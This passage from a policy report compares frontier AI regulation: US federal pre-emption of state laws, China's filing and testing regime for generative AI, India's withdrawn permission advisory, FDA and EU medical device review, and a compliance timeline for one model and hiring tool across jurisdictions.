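Two other efforts are harder to classify. The SAFE AI Act can't be compared in detail because it is only an outline, without legal text. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill they introduced in 2025 came closer to an approval regime, since it would have banned deploying an advanced system unless its developer took part in an Energy Department testing programme.

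### The dispute over pre-emption

OpenAI's blueprint, both Obernolte-Trahan texts, the Senate negotiators' plan and Anthropic's draft would all displace some state laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI with a ten-year moratorium, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called the moratorium "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

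On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order that tried to restrain state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and called for a legislative proposal to pre-empt them. A president can't repeal a state statute by order, so California's SB 53 stayed in force, and the order's effect depends on the lawsuits, the funding threat and Congress.

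Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone. Cruz warns of a "chaotic patchwork" of laws. Obernolte wants "clear rules of the road" for developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Expertise is another argument for pre-emption, because only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons specialists that some tests require.

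Opponents reply that Congress has been slow to act and that states have stepped in. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that pre-empting state laws would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

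The patchwork argument is fairly weak so far for frontier safety. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that they already essentially form a national framework. A company can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The argument would strengthen if more states passed laws with different thresholds or demanded separate audits.

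The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The July bill's pre-emption has no expiry date, but it covers only transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. It leaves alone state rules on how businesses use AI, child protection and government purchasing, and the California law would probably survive too.

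The July bill would forbid states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets, but a state could argue in court that duties already in force aren't new.

The timing of pre-emption could matter more than its scope. Khan warned that if pre-emption starts before the federal system works, developers could spend a period under neither state nor federal rules. Her example was OpenAI's blueprint, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same flaw. Its pre-emption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange audits. Commerce would need to write licensing rules before it could license verifiers, and continuing assessments would begin a year after it licensed the first verifier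 able to take on a client. If the bill became law as introduced, California could lose the power to enforce its framework requirement long before the federal replacement applied.

Congress could avoid this by having each part of the pre-emption take effect only when the matching federal duty does. Developers would still eventually get a single national standard, which is the main thing supporters of pre-emption are asking for.

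### What changes in January 2027

Control of Congress changes when the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then, including the FRONTIER Act and Warner's bills, lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The Senate talks never produced a bill, but the negotiators' roles may change, because a party that gains the majority in a chamber chooses the committee chairs and decides which bills get a vote.

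Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026, so the change gives Democrats more influence over the terms. A bill that overrides state laws and puts little in their place will probably be harder to pass. Democrats still can't legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. Proposals with sponsors from both parties therefore have the best chance of returning. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus to develop and endorse AI safety bills (Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

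The New York law and most of the Illinois law take effect two days before the new Congress meets. From then on, a federal bill that pre-empts state law would override duties that developers are already carrying out in three states.

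## Which countries have required registration or permission before release?

Since 2023, China has required companies to assess public-facing generative AI services and file them with the government, which no US law requires. Officials test the model themselves, and in practice a company has to wait until they accept the filing before releasing the service. In March 2024, India asked companies to get government permission before releasing under-tested models, but it dropped the request two weeks later.

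### Which Chinese services have to file

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", roughly those that could influence what many people think or get them to act together. Providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

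Regulators read that phrase broadly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, found that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users, even if a foreign company developed them. If a service based abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have it blocked.

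Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything. The EU's Act similarly excludes research and development from its scope.

Services that aren't exempt go through one of two procedures. The full procedure is a filing (*bei'an*) with the national CAC. Products that directly use a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter registration (*dengji*) with a local CAC office.

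| What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Offers the public a model it trained itself | Filing |
| Offers the public an unfiled open model running on its own servers | Filing |
| Offers the public an app that calls a filed model, for example through an API | Registration |
| Gives a tool only to its own staff | Neither |

The boundary between filing and registration is unclear for companies that modify a filed model. Zhu and Lü (2026), two Chinese lawyers, say in their guide *企业AI备案了吗？* that writing prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents doesn't normally require a new filing. Substantial retraining may require one, but no public rule specifies how much. The lawyers suggest looking at whether the model's weights and abilities have changed and whether the company now controls the model independently.

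### The filing procedure

Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies, lists the documents they must submit, including a filing form, a security assessment report, the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Companies that only need to register can leave out the assessment report.

The company must also provide two kinds of test account, one with its content filters on and one without them, so that officials can see both what the public would see and what the model produces by itself. CAISI asks American developers for models with reduced safeguards for much the same reason.

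A full filing then goes through these steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and gets the form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up the test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
4. If the service passes, the provincial office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out a second technical review.
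5. If the national CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list. If not, the company has to file again.

The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in its product or on the product's details page. Changing the service can require more paperwork. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

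### What a model has to score

The company's own assessment follows a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations (such as copyright infringement), harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

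The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question.

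| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusing questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusing questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Training data free of illegal or harmful content, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% |

In a sample of 1,000 questions, a model could give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass. The standard applies the test to the model's raw output, before any filters, which makes it harder to pass. But the 90 percent threshold is an average over all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 questions included the minimum of 20 on one risk, a model could get all 20 wrong and lose only about one percentage point.

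The standard isn't legally binding, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* calls it a de facto benchmark for filing a large model. Companies it applies to, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped write it. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, which covers an earlier version, explains that meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for a filing, because the authorities also run their own tests. They don't publish what those tests contain.

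### How many services pass, and how long it takes

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The numbers have grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the totals for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025.

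| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC's notice gives no waiting times, and there is little other evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, estimates three to six months for a filing and two to three months for a registration. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that testing took months of trial and error. That account describes the system's early period and may not match what companies experience now. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 filings.

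### Does filing amount to approval?

On paper, Article 17 requires companies to notify the CAC but does not expressly make them wait for its consent. The Article relies on a filing procedure that regulators introduced in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which let companies file up to ten working days after they started offering the service.

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether the filing process amounts to licensing in practice. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned filing into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, tried to settle the question by interviewing Chinese lawyers who had guided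 AI companies through the process between April and June 2024.

The interviews mostly support Sheehan. The lawyers described two parallel systems, the old algorithm filing, which is largely a formality, and a much harder one for large generative models. Officials test these models before launch, and a company may have to retrain its model several times to satisfy them. Zhang's description may fit companies that only build on a filed model, since they just register locally.

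Evidence on refusals is harder to find because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One of the lawyers said that a company can't really fail, since it can always adjust its model and try again. The Hangzhou company failed its first test, for reasons its employee called "not very clear", and passed on the second attempt (Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*). In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed a filing. The other 55 percent can't all be counted as refusals, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to release them.

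The authorities and app stores act against services that skip the procedure. In July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in China for lacking permits under an earlier rule, according to the law firm Han Kun. In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign that made unfiled and unregistered services a priority. Zhu and Lü report that its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, though that total covers every kind of violation. The Measures allow regulators to suspend a service in serious cases or if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

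China therefore requires approval in practice for public services that need a full filing. If the CAC does nothing, the service stays off the market, unlike a new model in the EU. But a Chinese company whose model doesn't pass may just get more comments, with no published criteria or final decision to challenge, which is probably harder to contest than a drug regulator's refusal. While it waits, the company may be able to sell to businesses or launch abroad, although Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes require filings for business products too.

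### How far the rules cover frontier risks

Whether a service must file depends more on its reach and content than on how dangerous its model is. A company has to file for a modest public chatbot, but not for a far more capable model that it uses internally. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the standards reflect the leadership's concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. None of the 31 risks in the standards specifically covers help with building biological weapons, skill at hacking or escape from human control.

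The broad headings on national security and terrorism could cover some dangerous answers. But an average pass mark of 90 percent is a poor fit for such risks, because a single correct answer about making a pathogen could do more harm than a hundred offensive ones. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) sees the same institutional pattern in CAISI's voluntary tests, but without China's emphasis on controlling information.

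Newer Chinese rules address severe risks more fully but do not make testing for them a condition of filing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes guidelines, updated by China's standards body in September 2025, for responding to emergencies involving generative AI. It also describes an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that refers to monitoring and assessing AI risks.

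China's separate rules on ethics review apply much earlier, before a project starts. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, applicants must submit their technical plans, data sources and an ethical risk assessment. The review body has 30 days to decide, and can reject the project or later suspend it. These rules could cover research that the generative AI Measures exempt, although an ethics review of a plan can't measure what the finished model will be able to do.

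Other proposals go further but have no legal force. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a model law that would require licences for high-risk AI activities, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

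China's leaders may decide whether to make any of this binding based on how they judge their position in the AI race. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017 as the country's view of its technological and economic strength has changed.

### A further check on models going abroad

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, for instance on a customer's servers in Singapore. Foreigners could still use the same model through a website, an app or an API without triggering the controls. By contrast, the US controls on Anthropic's models in June restricted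 that kind of remote access.

The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for future open-source exports. The commerce ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A Chinese developer could therefore face one check before offering a model to the public at home and a different kind of check before installing it abroad.

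### India's two-week permission rule

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory on 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election. It told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. Platforms also had to ensure their AI didn't discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections, and to report their compliance within 15 days. The previous month, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered the government with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

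The advisory didn't define "unreliable", set out any tests or give officials a deadline for answering. Since every large language model makes mistakes, a cautious lawyer could have read the advisory as covering all such models.

Start-up founders and investors objected to the advisory at once. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty. Within days the junior minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. He also described permission as a kind of insurance for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them over untested products. The ministry accepted that the advisory wasn't legally binding.

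On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped both the permission requirement and the 15-day report. Platforms could release under-tested models as long as they labelled the output as possibly unreliable.

India has continued to rely on labels and existing law. The ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* of November 2025 concluded that the country didn't need a separate AI law at that stage and recommended voluntary measures alongside existing laws. In February 2026 the government amended its internet rules to require platforms to label synthetic audio and images and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Neither the guidelines nor the amended rules require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

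## How do medical devices combine risk classes with prior approval?

In medical device law, a product's risk class determines whether an outside body must examine it before sale and how much evidence its manufacturer has to supply. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices under this system, which is probably the longest public record of prior review for AI. Manufacturers got most of them authorised by showing that they resembled an earlier product, without a trial proving that they help patients. In the EU, notified bodies examine devices, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements will also apply from 2 August 2028 unless the law changes first.

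### Three classes and three routes in the United States

US law first separates medical devices from other health software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only some AI health applications as devices, so a hospital's billing software, for example, needs no review.

Devices fall into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, most of which can go on sale without FDA review. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, and Class III covers the highest-risk ones, including those that keep patients alive. The table gives the three main routes to market, with figures from IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's compilation of FDA data and published studies. The last column covers the 691 AI devices on the FDA's list in October 2023.

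| Route | Which devices use it | What the manufacturer must show | Time allowed for FDA review | Share of AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II devices that resemble one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device | 90 days | 96.7% |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls that will apply | 150 days | 2.9% |
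| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Safety and effectiveness in their own right, usually with clinical evidence | 180 days | 0.4% |

In numbers of devices, that is about 668 clearances, 20 De Novo decisions and three approvals.

For a 510(k), the manufacturer names an earlier device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and its technology must be the same or differ only in ways that don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A device authorized through De Novo becomes a predicate for later ones, so one company's De Novo review can let its competitors use the easier 510(k) route. The first AI device, a system for rechecking Pap smears called PAPNET, needed full premarket approval in 1995.

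The FDA's September 2026 list of AI-enabled medical devices has 1,614 entries, with decisions up to 29 June. It includes 42 authorisations from the two decades to 2015 and 335 from 2025. Of the 181 from the first half of 2026, 135 were mainly for radiology. The list isn't complete, because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries and device codes for AI-related terms.

The 90-day target includes only the days the FDA spends reviewing. According to IntuitionLabs, AI devices cleared in 2025 took a median of 142 days from submission to clearance.

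### Device classes and the AI Act in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers assess most class I devices themselves, while devices in the other classes need assessment by a notified body. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default, IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

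The notified body checks the quality management system and the technical documentation, as under the AI Act. For a device, the documentation includes a clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's analysis of the evidence that the device is safe and works as intended.

The AI Act's product route to high-risk status covers only devices that need a notified body. If a reform of device law moved some software into the self-assessed class, that software would no longer be high-risk under this route, even if the AI Act itself were not amended.

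According to the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, both sets of rules are needed because device law deals with the product's general safety, while the AI Act adds requirements on problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Manufacturers can build the AI risk assessment into the risk and quality systems they already run. By 1 August 2027, a year before the requirements apply, the Commission must publish guidance on how to do this.

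Notified bodies will need to be competent in both medical devices and AI. To speed up their designation, the regulation provides for a single application covering device law and the AI Act, where the device law has such a procedure.

Europe's medical device rules have caused problems even without the AI requirements. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report on reforming the rules, acknowledges that supply shortages and withdrawals of critical devices emerged once the rules began to apply. The EU has extended the transition periods several times.

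### One stroke detector in both systems

Suppose a company makes software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist. In the United States this is a class II device. The FDA authorised the first such product, from Viz.ai, through De Novo in 2018, so the new company can look for a predicate and file a 510(k). It would typically test its software on archived scans that specialists have already read, and report the number of strokes detected and the number of false alarms.

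The route would change if the company wanted its software to diagnose strokes without a doctor. That is a different intended use, so the company could no longer rely on a predicate that only sends alerts.

In the EU, the same software would probably fall in class IIb because a missed stroke can cause serious harm, although a notified body might argue for class III.

| | United States | EU in 2026 | EU from 2 August 2028 under current law |
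|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Comparison with the predicate and performance tests | Technical documentation and clinical evaluation | The same, plus evidence on training data, logging, human oversight and robustness |
| Assessor | The FDA | A notified body, which the manufacturer chooses and pays | A notified body able to assess the AI requirements too |
| Time | Median of 142 days for AI devices in 2025 | No overall deadline in the regulation; often more than a year | No separate deadline for the AI requirements |
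| Result | Clearance with no expiry date | Certificate for up to five years, then CE marking | CE marking that covers both laws |

The American reviewer mainly asks whether the software is as safe and effective as its predicate, while the European reviewer asks whether the clinical evidence supports the claims made for the software. These tests overlap somewhat, because European manufacturers can sometimes rely on clinical data from an equivalent device. The two systems differ more in who decides, since a notified body can lose a manufacturer as a client and the FDA can't. The US system also has private reviewers, but they handled only about 3 percent of the AI submissions in the October 2023 list.

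### The proposal to take devices out of the AI Act's direct rules

The last column of that table may never apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* of 16 December 2025 would move medical devices and in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the 2026 amendment did with machinery. AI devices would formally remain under the Act but wouldn't have to meet its high-risk requirements, according to *AI in Medicine* from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's centre for health law. The Commission could add AI rules for devices later.

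The European Parliament tried to make the move sooner, through the 2026 amendment, and voted for it by a large majority on 26 March (Medical Device Network, 2026). But the Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to remain under both laws, and the industry association MedTech Europe concedes that the Council's position prevailed. That left the reform of device law as the main way to make the move.

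On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes the committee's text as largely keeping the Commission's proposal. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned of exemptions from the AI Act, so the committee appears to have kept the move to Section B. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and must then agree a text with the Council. In June, several member states supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, but some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements in device law.

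MedTech Europe wants a single compliance pathway. The law firm Hogan Lovells argues that the proposal isn't deregulation, since device law would still apply in full. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, would leave the law unchanged because the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the two sets of procedures. The TÜV-Verband's warning also has some weight, though the association's members earn money from independent checks.

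The proposal would let the Commission write equivalent AI requirements for medical devices but not require it to, so they might come late or not at all. For machinery, the EU ordered the Commission to write such requirements by a fixed date. The critics have the better argument on this point, and imposing the same kind of duty for devices would answer much of their objection while still giving manufacturers one pathway.

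Manufacturers face a timing problem whichever side wins. A company planning to release a new stroke detector in late 2028 has to start collecting evidence well before then, possibly for requirements that the EU will soon remove.

### How the FDA agrees to updates in advance

AI software can improve after clearance as its maker retrains it, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs another submission. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The manufacturer includes the plan in its original submission, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. The plan has three parts:

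- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The stroke company might plan to retrain its model twice a year on scans from more hospitals. Its protocol could require each new version to find at least 90 percent of blocked arteries in scans kept out of training, and at least 85 percent for each scanner brand. The company could then release a version to hospitals without a new submission only if it met both limits. Adding detection of brain bleeds would fall outside the plan and need a new submission.

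The AI Act also has a rule on planned changes, but providers that assess their own systems write their own plans. The FDA must authorise the plan, and under the principles it agreed with the Canadian and British regulators, plans should be "focused and bounded". The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. An industry analysis counted 295 AI clearances in 2025, of which 30 (about 10 percent) included a plan.

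With a plan, the FDA approves a testing procedure but doesn't review the updated model before it is used on patients, so the protection is only as good as the tests. If the scans reserved for testing all came from large city hospitals, an update could pass and still perform worse at a rural clinic with older equipment.

### How good is the evidence behind cleared devices?

Manufacturers make only limited evidence public. In a cross-sectional study of 691 cleared AI devices, summarised by IntuitionLabs, manufacturers cited a randomised clinical trial for only 1.6 percent of devices (about 11) and reported patient health outcomes for fewer than 1 percent. Companies later recalled 5.8 percent (about 40), mostly for software defects.

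The first two figures may understate what the FDA saw, because its public summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer can submit. Testing whether software can spot a blocked artery also doesn't require a randomised trial, but accuracy on archived scans doesn't establish that patients recover better. A hospital whose specialists already read scans within minutes might gain nothing from the alerts, and frequent false alarms could slow its staff down.

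The recall figure isn't enough to judge whether review works. The study has no comparison group of similar devices without AI or without review, and faults in the newest devices had little time to appear in the records. A recall can also be a minor software fix. The study doesn't cover almost half of the 1,614 devices now on the FDA's list, because the FDA authorised 751 of them after 2023.

Insurers have been slower than the FDA to accept these products. By mid-2024, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had assigned payment for only about ten AI devices. Billing rules partly explain the low number, but it is also consistent with the view that a device can be safe enough to sell before anyone has shown that it is worth paying for.

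### Lessons for general-purpose models

Regulators of general-purpose AI could also reserve the most demanding review for a small top class. They could copy change control plans for narrow updates whose tests the developer can specify in advance, such as a new filter against requests for help with weapons. They could also publish a list of what they have reviewed. Outsiders could study the evidence for AI devices and their recalls because the FDA publishes its decisions, whereas CAISI has disclosed most of its evaluations only as a total count.

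The rest is hard to copy mainly because device review depends on intended use. Once a company has specified that its software flags blocked arteries for specialists, the reviewer knows which scans to test it on, which mistakes matter and which earlier product to compare it with. A general-purpose model might be used both to draft contracts and to look for software vulnerabilities. No single test set represents all its uses, and an error rate that is harmless in one use could be fatal in another.

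Substantial equivalence transfers especially badly to frontier AI, because developers build new models to do things that earlier ones couldn't. A comparison can still work for one danger at a time, as in the EU Code of Practice's exception from outside evaluation. Change control plans also transfer poorly. A company can roughly predict how training on more brain scans will change a stroke detector, but a large new training run can give a general model abilities that nobody planned.

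The FDA has so far dealt with general models by reviewing particular products built on them. In 2026 it cleared an Aidoc tool that prioritises urgent scans using a foundation model, a broadly trained model that developers adapt to many tasks. Although the foundation model is general, the product has a defined medical use that the FDA can test. Products that generate open-ended answers are harder to review. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) found no authorised devices that used generative AI as of September.

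The FDA is considering a "competency assessment" for generative AI medical devices, which would start with benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirm the results in clinical use (AuntMinnie, *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The FDA (2026) also asked for comments by 19 October on how to match monitoring after release to the level of risk, and how to handle foundation models and AI agents.

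A competency assessment could suit a medical chatbot, since the questions users ask it vary widely but all concern health. For a model that isn't limited to one field, a regulator would first have to choose which dangers to test for, as with the US cyber benchmark, and a pass would be evidence only about those dangers.

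## What happens when one product falls under several regimes?

A developer that releases the same product in the EU, the United States and China has to meet each jurisdiction's requirements separately, which usually means doing similar work several times. But twice in 2026, US officials restricted Anthropic's models in ways that kept EU or British agencies from using or testing them.

### A model and a hiring tool on one timeline

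Suppose an American developer with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, above the EU's and California's thresholds. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the September White House accord. It also uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and it wants to release the model and the tool in all three places on 1 March 2027. It learns on 1 September 2026 that training will cross the EU threshold, and finishes training on 15 December.

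| Date | Step | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | EU: notify the Commission by this date | Model | Binding |
| 13 October 2026 | EU: finish the Code's safety framework | Model | Voluntary |
| 15 December 2026 | China: start the filing | Model | Binding for public services |
| 31 December 2026 | US: engage an outside auditor under the accord | Model | Voluntary |
| 15 January 2027 | US: give the government 45 days' access | Model | Proposed |
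| 16 January 2027 | US: give the government 30 days' access under the June order | Model | Voluntary |
| 15 February 2027 | US: release to trusted partners | Model | Voluntary |
| 1 March 2027 | EU: have tested the model and reduced its systemic risks | Model | Binding |
| 1 March 2027 | EU: send the AI Office the Code's model report | Model | Voluntary |
| 1 March 2027 | California, New York, Illinois: publish a report on the model | Model | Binding |
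| 1 March 2027 | EU: tell applicants they are dealing with AI, if the tool talks to them | Tool | Binding |
| 1 March 2027 | EU: complete a conformity assessment | Tool | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| 15 March to 15 June 2027 | China: complete the filing | Model | Binding for public services |
| 15 May to 15 September 2027 | China: complete the registration | Tool | Binding if offered to the public |
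| From 1 January 2028 | Illinois: undergo a yearly audit | Model | Binding |

The Chinese dates use Tech Jacks Solutions' estimated waiting times and assume that registration starts once the filing is complete. The 45-day entry only illustrates how long the wait under Warner's bill would be, because the bill lapses when the new Congress meets on 3 January.

Only China makes the developer wait for an official answer. Officials there test the trained model, so the developer can't file before mid-December. Even on the shortest estimates, the model would reach China two weeks late and the tool almost eleven weeks late. On the longest estimates, the tool would arrive more than six months late.

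In the EU and the US, the developer can keep its release date by planning ahead. The law firm Skadden suggests in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers consider whether to build the 30-day access period into their schedules.

The hiring tool faces far less scrutiny than the model. In the EU, it goes on sale nine months before the high-risk requirements begin, so it won't need a conformity assessment unless its design changes significantly. The US frontier laws and bills don't require anyone to check whether it discriminates, although ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers. In China, a tool that only employers use may not need registration, but one that interviews applicants by chat probably does.

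The developer can't avoid the EU rules by running the tool elsewhere. Article 2 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy, also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. An employer that ran the tool in Chicago to rank applicants for a job in Berlin would be covered. The same article lets member states pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, so the tool could also face national rules.

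### How many models would be waiting at once?

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is one every 12.25 days. Dividing the length of a review by that interval gives the average number of models under examination:

| Length of review | If all four models count | If two count | If one counts |
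|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 45 days | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

At its current pace, Google would have three or four models under review at once if each review took 45 days, and two or three if each took 30. If the seven weeks ran exactly from the first release to the fourth, the releases would be about 16 days apart, and the average number of models under review would fall to 2.8 for 45-day reviews and 1.8 for 30-day reviews. Google also may not keep up this pace all year.

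Counting only major models reduces the load a lot, but someone has to decide which models are major. Developers would have a reason to describe a large improvement as a minor update.

If the agency has enough staff to examine the models in parallel, each one comes out 45 days late but the pace of releases stays the same. If a single team examines them one at a time, a queue builds up. The team would finish the fourth model on day 180, about 143 days after Google submitted it. If all five developers with CAISI agreements released models at Google's pace, about 18 models would be under a 45-day review at any time.

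When several governments want to examine the same model, the total review time depends on whether their reviews overlap. Two 30-day reviews take 30 days if they run at the same time and 60 if the second agency waits for the first to finish.

### The same model, classified differently

A general assistant trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but it would fall below the threshold of all three US state laws. A smaller general-purpose model that is unusually good at hacking could be a covered frontier model under the June order even if it fell below every compute threshold. The Commission could still designate that model individually as posing systemic risk. In China, the developer's duty to file would not depend on the compute or hacking skill of either model.

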